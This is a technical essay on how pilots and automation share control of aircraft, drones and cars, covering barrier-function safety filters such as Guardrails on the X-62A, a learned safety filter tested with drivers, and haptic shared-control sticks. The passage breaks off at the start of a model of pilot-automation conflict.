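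Finding a suitable $h$ is difficult. A real aircraft can't change its descent rate instantly, and its controls have limits, so a badly chosen $h$ can require a command that the aircraft can't carry out. Using the margin from a simulated backup manoeuvre avoids this, because the backup controller always provides at least one safe command. But the filter then has to calculate how the whole simulated path would change if the current state changed slightly. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, report that this calculation typically needs a desktop-class processor to keep up with flight, whereas their drone carried only a 10-gram microcontroller.

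### Fading in the backup manoeuvre

They therefore gave up the search for the nearest safe command and returned to blending, with the backup controller as the machine. Guardrails, the system that Singletary and colleagues later flew on the X-62A, uses the same method. Many times a second, the software

1. simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state;
2. finds the smallest margin, $h$, to any limit along the simulated path;
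3. sets the machine's share to $\lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$;
4. blends the pilot's command with the backup's, using that share.

The designer chooses β, which sets how close to the limit the backup begins to matter. Suppose β is 0.01 per foot. The pilot is pushing the nose down and commands 0.5 g, while the backup controller commands 1.2 g to level off.

| Smallest simulated margin | Machine's share, λ | Load factor sent to the aircraft |
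|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 0.01 | 0.50 g |
| 300 ft | 0.05 | 0.53 g |
| 100 ft | 0.37 | 0.76 g |
| 20 ft | 0.82 | 1.07 g |
| 0 ft | 1 | 1.20 g |

The margin in the first column is how far above the minimum the aircraft would be at the lowest point of the simulated recovery, not how far above it the aircraft is now. A jet in a steep dive could be 1,000 feet above the minimum and have a margin of only 100 feet, because it would lose the other 900 during the simulated recovery.

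The table also shows how far a pilot who keeps pushing can reduce the margin. Level flight takes about 1 g, so if the backup controller kept commanding 1.2 g, the two commands would balance at λ = 0.71, where the margin is about 34 feet. A pilot who pushed harder, commanding 0 g, would reduce the margin to about 18 feet.

The blend keeps the aircraft in the safe set, even though averaging two safe commands can produce a dangerous one, as the tower example showed. Before the aircraft can leave the safe set, $h$ must pass through zero. At that point λ is 1 and the aircraft receives only the backup command, which by definition keeps it in the safe set. A poor average further inside the set only reduces the margin, which raises λ.

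Blending the pilot's command with the backup's can still block a safe maneuver. If the pilot steers to the right of an obstacle and the backup turns left, the blend may straighten the path until the backup takes over. This avoids a collision, but the pilot loses a turn that was also safe. The software checks only whether the backup would still work from the current state, not whether the pilot's own path would have worked.

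The proof assumes that the model used for the simulation is correct, that the backup controller can hold its final condition, and that the backup command varies smoothly with the aircraft's state. The last assumption may fail for a turn. Guardrails turns left or right depending on which way is shorter, so for a jet flying straight at a boundary, a tiny change in heading could reverse the choice. Singletary and colleagues leave out the exact design of their backup controller, so it isn't clear how they handled this.

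Blending is also less precise than the nearest-command filter. Suppose an aircraft flies fast and close alongside a fence. Moving along the fence is harmless, and a filter that accounts for which direction is dangerous can allow it. Blending takes only part of the pilot's authority, but it scales down the whole command, including the harmless part.

In exchange, the blend is fast to compute and steady near the limit. In a simulated test with an inverted pendulum, Singletary, Swann and colleagues found it about ten times quicker to compute than the nearest-command filter. When both were set to allow a rapid approach to the limit, only the nearest-command filter oscillated there.

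### A racing drone at 104 km/h

A human pilot flew the drone, and the filter altered the rotation rates and throttle that the pilot commanded. The fence was an invisible box. The backup controller stopped the drone and, if the drone was already too close to the fence, also moved it back inside. A backup that only stopped the drone at the fence would leave λ at 1, and the pilot could never fly away again. An earlier version of the method tended to get stuck this way.

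A single value of β did not suit all speeds. A setting that braked smoothly from 100 km/h would have kept a slow drone needlessly far from the fence. The researchers therefore divided the margin by the speed towards the fence:

$$\lambda = e^{-\beta h / v}$$

In one test the pilot reached 104 km/h and tried to fly through the fence. The drone started braking 15 metres away, tilted almost 90 degrees and stopped 1.7 metres short. If it was still flying at 104 km/h when it started braking, it slowed at an average of about 3 g. In another test the pilot stopped sending commands when the drone was 70 metres up, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell at up to 60 km/h before the filter stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground.

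In each of four further flights, the pilot tried to fly the drone across the fence two to four times, and it never crossed. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) extends the method to several drones, using backup manoeuvres that vary over time because fixed ones can leave the drones deadlocked.

### Guardrails on a fighter jet

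A jet can't stop at a fence, so its backup manoeuvre has to be a turn. Guardrails used a level 180-degree turn, which leads away from the fence and holds altitude at the same time. In a level turn at airspeed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$, the radius and load factor are

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}, \qquad N = \frac{1}{\cos\phi}$$

At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the turn radius is about 2.4 kilometres and the pilot feels 2 g. At 75 degrees, the radius shrinks to about 1.1 kilometres and the load rises to 3.9 g. A jet flying straight at the fence must start turning at least one radius away, and slightly earlier to allow for rolling into the turn. The team tuned the turn in simulation and asked pilots how it felt.

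The simulation's model treats the jet as a point mass, ignores wind, and assumes that the aircraft always points exactly where it is going and that roll rate and load factor settle smoothly towards their commanded values. When several limits apply, $h$ is the smallest margin. The software measured the margin for the fence as time to collision instead of distance.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, completing 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot flew the jet and deliberately tried to exceed the limits.

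Guardrails enforced load-factor limits of 0.2 g and 4 g with a clamp and no look-ahead. When the pilot pulled hard, the command sent to the aircraft stayed within the limits, but the measured load factor briefly overshot them by fractions of a g. The real jet responds in a more complicated way than the model. The researchers suggest setting the clamp slightly inside the true limit, or treating load factor like altitude, with a better model of the controls.

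For the altitude test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and pushed against the ceiling, then the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and λ stayed below 1. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ fell quickly and the aircraft responded normally to the stick again.

However, the jet bounced gently up and down while the pilot held it against a limit. The pilot's push reduced the margin, λ rose, and the backup command countered the push. The margin then recovered, λ fell, and the pilot's push dominated again. This bouncing is a milder form of the rapid switching that a takeover trigger can cause. Raising λ more sharply near the limit, or using a stronger backup manoeuvre, would reduce the bouncing but also take more control from the pilot. The team kept the pilot's authority and accepted the bouncing. Guardrails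 also intervened rather far from the floor, which the team attributes to an imperfect backup manoeuvre and an imperfect choice of λ.

The filter blocked much more of the pilot's command at the geofence, a boundary on the map that the jet must not cross. The jet flew straight at the boundary, and after about 25 seconds Guardrails began to bank it until it flew parallel. For about the next 25 seconds, the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side, but λ stayed close to 1 and the jet hardly rolled. The pilot had almost no control during that time, even though the formula allows control to be shared.

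Other tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot approached the fence and the floor together with the nose about five degrees down. Guardrails banked the jet to about 60 degrees and commanded 1 to 3 g, which turned it away from the fence and raised the nose. In another, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees and blocked the pilot's attempts to roll towards the fence, then handed back control when the pilot flew away. The pilot turned back to try again and reached the floor at about the same time. When the pilot pulled up hard, Guardrails let the jet climb but limited the command to 4 g. This comes closest to a true partial veto, because Guardrails allowed the pull and removed only the excess. In a third test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for 10 minutes without crossing the fence or the floor.

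Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, counting the small load-factor overshoots as acceptable. Deliberate attacks are a tougher test than ordinary flying, but 14 successes in 14 tries would be unsurprising even if the true failure rate were one in ten. The tests also came from one aircraft over two weeks. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops robot safety software from this line of research.

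The guarantee covers only the limits engineers include. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. The team proposes adding limits on pitch angle and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. They justify their simple model by pointing to drones and legged robots that stayed safe with even cruder models. However, they don't calculate how far the model's errors could carry an F-16 past a limit.

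No part of Guardrails is a learned controller, and a human supplied the commands in all of these flights. The method would accept a neural network's commands in the same way, since it requires only knowledge of what the backup would do. It is therefore a plausible last stage after a learned copilot, but the 2024 flights didn't test that combination. Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft in separate tests. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights.

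### Learning what is safe

Guardrails needs a model to simulate and an escape manoeuvre that engineers have worked out beforehand. The filter in *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) needs neither. The researchers tested it in a car-racing simulator, Assetto Corsa, and treated the simulator's equations as unknown.

Their starting point is a margin $g(x)$, the smaller of the distance to the edge of the track and the distance to the nearest other car. The safety value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the car would ever reach if it drove as safely as possible from now on:

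$$V(x) = \min\left\{g(x),\ \max_u V(x')\right\}$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows action $u$. This resembles the margin in Guardrails, but with the best possible escape in place of a fixed turn. If $V$ were exact, it would therefore give the largest possible safe set. A second function, $Q(x,u)$, gives the same smallest margin if the driver takes action $u$ now and the car drives as safely as possible afterwards.

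The filter accepts an action if

$$Q(x,u) \ge \gamma\,V(x)$$

and otherwise looks for the acceptable action closest to the driver's. The researchers set γ to 0.7. Suppose the safest driving from here would keep a margin of 10 metres, so an action needs a $Q$ of at least 7. If the driver's steering and braking score 8, the filter leaves them alone. If they score 4, the filter changes them just enough to reach 7, although the car was not yet about to crash. A higher γ makes the ride smoother but changes the driver's commands more.

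A conventional barrier filter uses a model to work out how a command will change $h$. Here a neural network supplies $Q$ directly. Its input is 133 numbers describing the car, the track and the nearest opponent, and it was trained by reinforcement learning for 12.8 million steps. This took over three weeks because the game runs only in real time. The network learns little about danger when the car restarts from rest in the middle of the track, so the researchers first drove the car up to speed and then gave it random or deliberately harmful commands, including full throttle into corners, since people often brake too late.

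Training also produced a fallback policy, which tries to take the safest action in every state. A "last-resort" filter used the same network but did nothing until $V$ reached zero, then gave the fallback policy full control. This filter is in effect a takeover system, so the experiment compared two ways of intervening based on the same estimate of danger.

### Eighty-three drivers

Twenty-nine people drove with the human-centred filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with none. The researchers balanced the groups by driving experience. Beforehand, they told participants only that they might receive AI assistance. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes in their assigned condition. Whenever a filter changed a command, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the change.

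People driving with the human-centred filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than people driving without help. Most of the reduction came from keeping cars on the track. The filter did not significantly reduce collisions with other cars, and its failure rate was not significantly different from the last-resort filter's.

Oh, Lidard and colleagues measured how much control drivers kept by computing the distance between the driver's input and the input the car received, across steering, throttle and brake, each of which ranged from −1 to 1.

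| | Human-centred filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The averages appear to include moments without intervention. If so, a typical correction was about 0.6 with the human-centred filter and 1.5 with the last-resort filter. Although the human-centred filter intervened more often, its corrections were smaller, and people felt significantly more in control with it. They also found the drive smoother and were more satisfied.

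The researchers also conclude that the human-centred filter does not reduce drivers' sense of control compared with driving alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average rating for control. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 30 people. The study also provides little evidence on whether drivers could predict what the filter would do, because their answers to the two questions meant to measure this hardly agreed. Drivers also felt no physical motion, whereas a pilot would feel it immediately when a filter changed a turn.

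### What a learned value costs

The mathematical guarantee holds only if $V$ and $Q$ are correct, and a trained network only approximates them. Lidard and colleagues found that safety was unsatisfactory when they searched all possible combinations of steering, throttle and brake that met the condition for the one closest to the driver's. This kind of search can select actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

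To fix this, they considered only actions on the straight line between the driver's action and the fallback policy's. The software tests 2,000 points on this line and picks the acceptable one closest to the driver's action. The filter therefore blends the two actions, with λ as small as the condition allows. Unlike Guardrails, it checks the blended command itself. If the driver steers right to avoid an obstacle and the fallback steers left, the software can accept the right turn unchanged and reject the average of the two, which would hit the obstacle, provided the network rates both the right turn and the average correctly.

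However, the filter can only choose commands on the line between the pilot's command and the fallback policy's. If a driver steers well but brakes too late, the ideal filter would add braking and leave the steering alone. This filter also moves the steering towards the fallback policy's choice, unless the driver and the policy already agree on the steering.

Guardrails can also be wrong, because its model is a simplification, but its errors are easier to find. Engineers can compare the simulated turn with a real one, measure the difference and add a margin, as the load-factor overshoots showed. A learned value has no equation to inspect, and it is least reliable in situations that training rarely covered. Statistical tests and formal verification can provide some assurance about a learned value, but the researchers did not attempt either. They also did not train against an opponent that tries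 to cause a crash, because a filter trained that way would never let the driver overtake.

One possible compromise for an aircraft is to base gentle early corrections on a learned value and keep a model-based filter behind it to enforce the hard limits. Neither the driving study nor the Guardrails flights tested this combination.

### Changing the request instead of the control surface

A pilot's command usually goes to an inner controller, which compares the requested motion with the actual motion and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. A filter can change the request before it reaches the inner controller, or it can change the inner controller's output, which is the control input to the aircraft. Control engineers call the request the reference signal.

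Autenrieb used a barrier filter to keep a simulated missile within its flight limits (*Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions*, 2025). In July 2026, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues proposed moving such a filter to the reference signal and described what can go wrong when it acts on the control input (*Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection*).

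One danger is integrator windup. Many inner controllers add up the remaining error over time and push harder as the total grows, which removes small persistent errors. Suppose the pilot asks for 6 g and a filter on the surface command holds the aircraft at 4 g. The inner controller measures a constant error of 2 g. After five seconds it has accumulated 10 g-seconds of error, and when the filter stops limiting the command, the stored correction can make the aircraft lurch. If the filter instead reduces the request to 4 g, the error is close to zero and little accumulates.

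The other reason to filter the reference rather than the controller's output is certification. Engineers work hard to show that an inner controller keeps the aircraft stable even when its behaviour differs somewhat from the model. Overriding the controller's output changes the system they certified, whereas filtering the reference leaves the controller unchanged, so a reference filter should be easier to add to an existing aircraft.

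The filter looks for the reference $r$ that satisfies the barrier condition and is nearest to the requested one. To predict the effect of $r$, it uses a model of the aircraft and inner controller together, whereas a filter on the control input needs only a model of the aircraft.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated missile with no pilot. The reference signal swung repeatedly beyond the missile's limits. The filter kept the angle of attack within ±15 degrees and the pitch rate within 30 degrees per second. Without the filter, the missile exceeded both limits.

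The results do not support the paper's strongest claim, that filtering the reference preserves the system's stability margins. One such margin, the gain margin, measures how far the strength of the control response could differ from the model before the system became unstable. It fell from 16.4 decibels (a factor of about 6.6) with the filter inactive to 7.56 decibels (a factor of about 2.4) with it active. The filter adjusts the request according to the missile's current state, so it adds a feedback loop. The researchers derive a limit on how strongly the filter can react for the system to keep a chosen rate of recovery, but respecting that limit can mean that the filter steps in earlier.

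They also acknowledge that, for this linear missile model, filtering the reference and filtering the control input produce the same behaviour. The inner controller in the test also had no integrator, so the simulation could not show how the proposal helps with windup. The case for the proposal therefore depends on how easily it fits around an existing controller, which matters a good deal when that controller took years to certify.

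The flight tests had already used a similar approach, in which the racing drone's filter and Guardrails both changed the requested motion and left the existing flight controller to carry it out. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* uses this kind of filter to restrain the automation instead of the pilot.

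## What changes when the two controllers push on the same stick?

A filter that alters the pilot's request leaves the stick where the pilot put it. The pilot may be holding the stick 10 degrees to the right while the computer passes on only 5, and can't feel the difference through the stick. Haptic shared control removes this mismatch. A motor pushes the stick towards the computer's target position, the pilot pushes it towards their own, and the aircraft follows the stick's actual position. If the motor holds the stick at 5 degrees, the pilot can see it there and feel the push.

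The pilot and the learned controller can push on the same stick only if it is an active stick, which contains motors. Designers left active sticks out of early fly-by-wire controls because of problems with size, power and stability.

### Two springs on one stick

An arm holding a stick acts roughly like a spring, in that it pushes harder the further the stick is from where the pilot wants it. Engineers can program the motor to behave the same way. In *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020) use this model for a driver and an automatic system that turn the same steering wheel. The model works equally well for a stick.

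Let $x_p$ be the pilot's target position, $x_m$ the machine's, and $K_p$ and $K_m$ the stiffness of each spring. The stick comes to rest at the position $x$ where the two pushes balance:

$$K_p\,(x_p - x) = K_m\,(x - x_m)$$

Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{K_p\,x_p + K_m\,x_m}{K_p + K_m}$$

The stick settles at the weighted average from the blending formula, with $\lambda = K_m/(K_p + K_m)$. Suppose the pilot pushes the stick toward +10 degrees and the machine pushes it toward −5. If the pilot's arm has a stiffness of 4 newtons per degree and the motor has 2, the stick rests at (40 − 10)/6 = +5 degrees. If the pilot tenses the arm to a stiffness of 13, the stick moves to (130 − 10)/15 = +8.

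| Pilot's arm | Stiffness (N per degree) | Stick position | Machine's share, λ | Force from each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand off the stick | 0 | −5° | 1 | 0 N |
| Very relaxed | 0.5 | −2° | 0.80 | 6 N |
| Ordinary grip | 4 | +5° | 0.33 | 20 N |
| Tense | 13 | +8° | 0.13 | 26 N |

So the pilot sets λ by tensing opposing muscles to stiffen the arm, usually without thinking about it. Arm stiffness can vary widely. In *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues (2022) built a simulated driver to match measurements of people holding a steering wheel. To match tense arms, the simulated driver had to correct position errors 7.5 times as strongly as for relaxed arms, and also respond to force.

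The shared stick also avoids the centred-stick problem that the SAPS rule would have on a jet. A pilot who wants the stick centred holds it there against the motor, and letting go gives the machine full control.

Tensing the arm never quite brings the stick to +10 degrees, because the machine always has some influence on it. The pilot can get there by aiming past the target. With an arm stiffness of 4, this means pushing as if aiming for +17.5 degrees, with a force of 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3-kilogram bag. In a computer blend, exaggerating the input this way takes no extra effort and can go unnoticed.

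The formula applies only once the stick has stopped moving. It leaves out the weight of the arm and stick, friction, and any spring that returns the stick to the centre. It also has the main flaw of averaging. If the pilot and the machine steer toward opposite sides of the tower with equal stiffness, the stick stays centred.

*An experimental comparison of haptic and automated pilot support systems* directly tests whether it matters that pilots can feel the help. Pilots performed a tracking task with a haptic aid, with automation they could not feel, and with no aid. The haptic aid and the automation gave the same command when no pilot was in the loop, so any difference between them had to come from how pilots reacted. The haptic aid improved performance. The two-spring model also suggests a disadvantage, since a stiff arm absorbs part of a helpful push but has no effect on a correction that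 the computer adds after the stick.

### The horse and the rider

In the 2000s, Griffiths and Gillespie studied shared control with a motorised steering wheel. Around the same time, a group at NASA's Langley Research Center used a horse and rider as a model for a better way to connect pilots with automation. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) points out that a rider can read a map while the horse avoids the trees. The rider still feels where the horse is going and can shorten the reins to take more direct control.

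The resulting flight control concept is the H-mode. Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues, in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*, describe two ways of flying with it:

- With tight reins, the pilot flies and the motor stays passive unless the automation detects a hazard. It then pushes the stick towards a safe path. If the pilot doesn't resist, the push turns the aircraft away.
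- With loose reins, the automation flies a path or procedure by moving the stick. The pilot can rest a hand on the stick to feel what it is doing, adjust the path with light pressure, or take over with a firm, sustained input.

A pilot flying with tight reins may have good reason to continue towards a hazard that the automation has misjudged. Goodrich and colleagues suggest that once the pilot has clearly shown an informed intention to continue, the automation should reduce its push or stop pushing. But force on the stick doesn't show whether the intention is informed, because a pilot who leans steadily on the stick by mistake applies the same force as one who has seen the hazard and decided to go on.

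The designers limited how far ahead the pilot could program the aircraft, to keep the pilot physically involved at regular intervals. At major turns, the pilot has to steer onto the next part of the route. At decision height on a landing approach, the pilot has to confirm that it is safe to continue, and without that confirmation the aircraft breaks off the approach.

None of this automation was a learned controller. In an early study with a simulated vehicle that moved in one dimension, a researcher behind a curtain performed part of the automation by hand, using a second stick linked electronically to the participant's. This let the team try out different pushes and vibrations before programming them.

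### What pilots did with it

Turbulence was a worry because it shakes both the aircraft and the pilot's arm, and the system interprets forces from that arm. *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System* reports a test in a motion simulator at Langley. According to Goodrich, Schutte and Williams, in *Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update*, five pilots each flew with cockpit motion but no turbulence, with turbulence but no motion, and with both. The pilots rated the tasks on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale, where higher numbers mean that an aircraft is harder to fly.

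The ratings typically rose slightly in turbulence, but the pilots didn't find the increase objectionable. All five said the system was easy or very easy to learn. The turbulence results are encouraging, but the test didn't compare the H-mode with a conventional autopilot, so it can't show that the H-mode was better.

A second experiment did make that comparison. In *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, Schutte, Goodrich and Williams had 24 pilots fly routes on a desktop simulator by hand, with full automation, and with a simplified version of the haptic system. With this version, the pilot steered onto each straight segment and pulled a trigger, and the automation held the aircraft there until the next turn. The pilots also did sums and watched for dots on a screen.

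For flying alone, 15 pilots preferred the haptic system, 6 preferred full automation and 3 preferred flying by hand. Average mental workload was 12.5 on a 20-point scale with the haptic system and 16.6 when flying by hand. The pilots' awareness of the flight, as tested by questions, did not differ significantly between the haptic system and full automation.

When the researchers switched off the automation without warning, pilots took an average of 26.4 seconds to notice with the haptic system and 117.0 seconds with full automation. The difference was statistically significant, but it rested on only 16 measurements, and the times under full automation varied greatly. The failures also differed. Under full automation, the aircraft kept turning in circles. With the haptic system, the automation would not re-engage after a turn, so a pilot who pulled the trigger as usual would soon notice the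 failure.

The simplified system also tested little of the two-spring idea, because the pilot and the automation mostly took turns, with the pilot flying the corners and the automation the straight lines. The results support giving pilots something to do at regular intervals, but they provide little evidence about how well people fly while a motor pushes against their hand.

### How hard the motor should push

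A push that gently guides one pilot may jerk another's hand across the cockpit. If the motor applies a fixed force $F$, the stick moves by

$$\Delta x = \frac{F}{K_{\text{arm}} + K_{\text{stick}}}$$

where $K_{\text{stick}}$ is the stiffness of the stick's own centring spring. Suppose that spring has a stiffness of 1 newton per degree. A push of 12 newtons moves a relaxed arm with a stiffness of 2 by 4 degrees, but moves a tense arm with a stiffness of 11 by only 1 degree. If the designer tests the system on tense pilots and raises the force to 48 newtons to get the same 4 degrees, a relaxed pilot's stick will move by 16.

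Designers have often set these forces by trial and error. For a system that helps drone pilots avoid collisions, researchers at Delft University of Technology instead based the forces on how the pilot's arm responds. Sunil worked on this in a master's thesis, *Tuning of a Haptic Collision Avoidance System for UAV Teleoperation* (2014). Smisek, Sunil and colleagues developed it into a tuning method in *Neuromuscular-system-based tuning of a haptic shared control interface for UAV teleoperation* (2017). The designer first decides how the pilot should hold the stick, for instance relaxed enough to follow the guidance, and then scales the force to produce the intended movement in an arm held that way.

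This solves the scaling problem for one assumed arm stiffness, but a pilot's arm stiffness varies. People tense up when they are startled or concentrating hard, and the same push then has less effect. A pilot in sudden trouble may therefore get the least guidance, unless the system measures arm stiffness in flight or responds to something that reveals it.

Grip force is one such sign. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues tested a system with eight participants in which the operator's grip force set the strength of the guidance. They propose that the same mechanism could act as a manual override if the guidance malfunctions. Unlike in the plain two-spring arrangement, the motor itself changes its push, so the operator doesn't have to overcome all of it by strength.

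### Feeling the edge of the flight envelope

Haptic forces can also mark a limit without guiding the pilot along a path. Modern fly-by-wire aircraft limit the pilot's inputs to keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, loads and attitudes it can safely fly. Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Flying by Feeling* that when automation overrules an input, pilots can become confused about what mode it is in, even if lights or sounds announce the change. They propose letting the pilot feel the limit through the stick before reaching it.

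A simple way to do this is to stiffen the stick near the limit. Suppose it resists with 2 newtons per degree up to 8 degrees of deflection and 10 newtons for each degree beyond that. Pulling to 8 degrees takes 16 newtons, and pulling to 10 takes 36. The pilot can still pull past 8 degrees, but is unlikely to do so by accident. The extra back pressure on the Boeing 777's controls follows the same principle.

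Feeling the limits of safe flight through the stick is particularly useful because those limits can change. Ice on the wings, for instance, can make an aircraft stall at a speed that would normally be safe, so the pilot's experience of where the limit lies becomes misleading. In *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2019) had professional pilots fly a model of an Airbus A320 in a Delft research simulator, in two scenarios: icing and windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Their *Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection* (2020) explains how they designed the forces. The system used no learned controller.

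Heavier stick forces near the flight limits can make a fighter harder to maneuver. In *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection*, Altunkaya, Erol and colleagues (2024) connected an active sidestick to a detailed aircraft simulation. They used it to protect the flight envelope and to prevent pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's late corrections make the aircraft's swings larger. They caution that these features may significantly reduce agility.

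### What the pilot pays

The two-spring model predicts that the pilot and the machine push against each other only while their targets differ. In the example with the ordinary grip, the pilot holds 20 newtons for as long as the disagreement lasts. Tensing the arm to regain authority raises this to 26 newtons and makes the arm's muscles work against each other. This effort is easy to sustain for a few seconds but tiring over a long flight.

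Mbanisi and colleagues had their simulated driver overtake another car while a haptic assistance system turned the same wheel. When the driver and the system agreed, driving improved and the driver's workload fell. Conflicts raised the workload and led to unsafe manoeuvres. Both the car and the driver were simulated, but the results are consistent with earlier experiments on people.

A pilot and a controller can agree about where to go but disagree about how to fly there. Morcos, Saetti and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Body Haptic Cueing for Augmented Pilot Perception in Position/Velocity Tracking Tasks*, tested eight people in a flight simulator, including three US Navy test pilots. The cues acted on the whole body, not through a shared stick. They significantly improved hovering, especially in poor visibility, but worsened performance in a slalom because the preset guidance did not match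 the pilots' own ways of flying it. There are many good ways to fly a slalom, and guiding forces push the pilot toward one of them, while a hover leaves much less room for disagreement.

On a shared stick, over-reliance gives the machine more physical control. A pilot who trusts the guidance relaxes, and in the earlier example, if the pilot's stiffness is 0.5, the machine's share rises to 80%. If the machine's target is wrong, the aircraft mostly follows it until the pilot notices and tenses. Feeling the stick move may help the pilot notice, but a pilot who has learned to follow the push could mistake a wrong push for a correct one.

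### Machines that yield or stiffen

The usual response to these problems is to let the machine change its stiffness as the pilot does. In 2012, Abbink, Mulder and Boer argued for haptic shared control as a way to shift authority smoothly between human and machine. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015) credits them with introducing the "level of haptic authority", which describes how forcefully the interface connects the two sides' inputs. Older scales of automation assign each task to the human or the machine, so they can't describe both steering at once.

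With the pilot's stiffness at 4 and the same targets as before, lowering the motor's stiffness from 2 to 0.5 moves the stick from +5 to about +8.3 degrees and cuts the opposing force from 20 newtons to about 7. Raising the motor's stiffness from 2 to 8 instead moves the stick to 0 degrees and doubles the force to 40 newtons. The algorithm has to determine whether to raise or lower the motor's stiffness.

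The main simulation results come from cars. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, let software choose the stiffness by looking a short time ahead and minimising a cost. In simplified form, and written for a stick, the cost is

$$w_1\,|x_p - x| + w_2\,|x_m - x| + w_3\,|T|$$

where $T$ is the twisting force between the human's side of the controls and the machine's. The three terms penalise departing from the human's target, departing from the machine's, and fighting. The designer chooses the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$.

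In one simulation, a driver and an automatic system had both detected an obstacle. When the aim was to leave the driver in charge, the system chose a lower stiffness and the disagreement shrank. When the driver's steering was too weak to avoid the obstacle, the system increased its stiffness and steered the car around it. Both outcomes are sensible, but the hard part of arbitration is judging which situation the system is in, and someone has to tell it.

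The other 2020 study, by Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, compared fixed and adaptive stiffness when the driver and the system steered in opposite directions. With fixed stiffness, the two commands cancelled and the wheel stayed close to zero. With adaptive stiffness, the system yielded, the wheel turned, and the commands conflicted much less. The algorithm was also meant to maintain a minimum steering force for a safe manoeuvre. This rule covered only the size of the combined force, not its direction, so steering to either side would satisfy it. Raising the minimum increased the conflict between the driver and the system.

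These simulations gave the system the driver's intended angle, the stiffness of the driver's arms and the force needed for safety, all of which a real system would lack. Izadi and colleagues planned to estimate stiffness from grip force and to establish the driver's intention by asking participants to follow a set path. The second method works in an experiment but not on an ordinary drive or in air combat.

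Nishimura and colleagues tested a simpler rule for a lane-keeping system with people in a driving simulator. The software multiplied the driver's force and the system's force separately by the car's sideways speed. A positive result meant that the force was in the direction the car was moving sideways. If the driver's result was positive and the system's was negative over a short period, the driver was overcoming the system's resistance, and the system reduced its force. Once that force had dropped to 30% of its normal strength, the software treated the driver's steering as an intended lane change and made the next lane its new target.

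This significantly improved lane keeping and made lane changes smoother, but it did not significantly change how hard drivers pushed or how far they turned the wheel. Under this rule, the controller doesn't have to guess the driver's intention in advance, because the driver's resistance reveals it. But a road has only a few lanes, while a pilot who resists a push to the left could want any of countless other paths. The controller also yields to a driver who resists its help while drifting into danger, so it would need a separate safety system as a backup.

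### Guiding forces from learned controllers

Learning has begun to enter haptic shared control in two places, the choice of force and the choice of how strongly to apply it.

*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) describes a learned policy that applies a guiding force. The human and the policy each command a force in three dimensions, and the surgical tool receives the sum. The maximum is 0.04 newtons per axis, which suits delicate work. During training, either a second learned policy or a fixed spring-like model simulates the human. For tests with a real operator, the researchers freeze the robot's policy and replace the simulated human with the operator's input.

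The policy can therefore have the same problem as a copilot trained with the wrong simulated pilot, and the stiffness of the operator's arm complicates it further. A policy trained against only one fixed stiffness may push too hard on a relaxed operator and too weakly on a tense one.

*Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) describes a system that uses control barrier functions to compute the force a drone pilot feels, and learns from demonstrations how strong each pilot wants that force to be. The researchers tested it in a drone simulator by replaying the same recorded flight with the standard, demonstrated and learned forces. This measures how well the software reproduces a preference, but it does not test whether the pilot flies better or more safely. They also ran the learned settings on a small DJI Tello drone, but they present that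 test only as a demonstration because the standard and personalised settings were used in separate manual flights. A preference for weak forces could leave a pilot with too little warning near an obstacle.

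## How do the pilot and the automation come to fight each other?

When the pilot and the automation move the same stick, the pilot can feel the motor pushing back. In most aircraft, their commands combine further along, in a computer or at the tail, and the pilot notices only what is left after they partly cancel. A conflict can therefore grow for some time while the aircraft flies almost normally.

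### A small model of the conflict

Let $x$ be an aircraft's height in metres above or below some level, and let each command be a climb rate in metres per second. The height changes at the rate of the summed commands:

$$\dot x = u_{\text{pilot}} + u_{\text{machine}}$$

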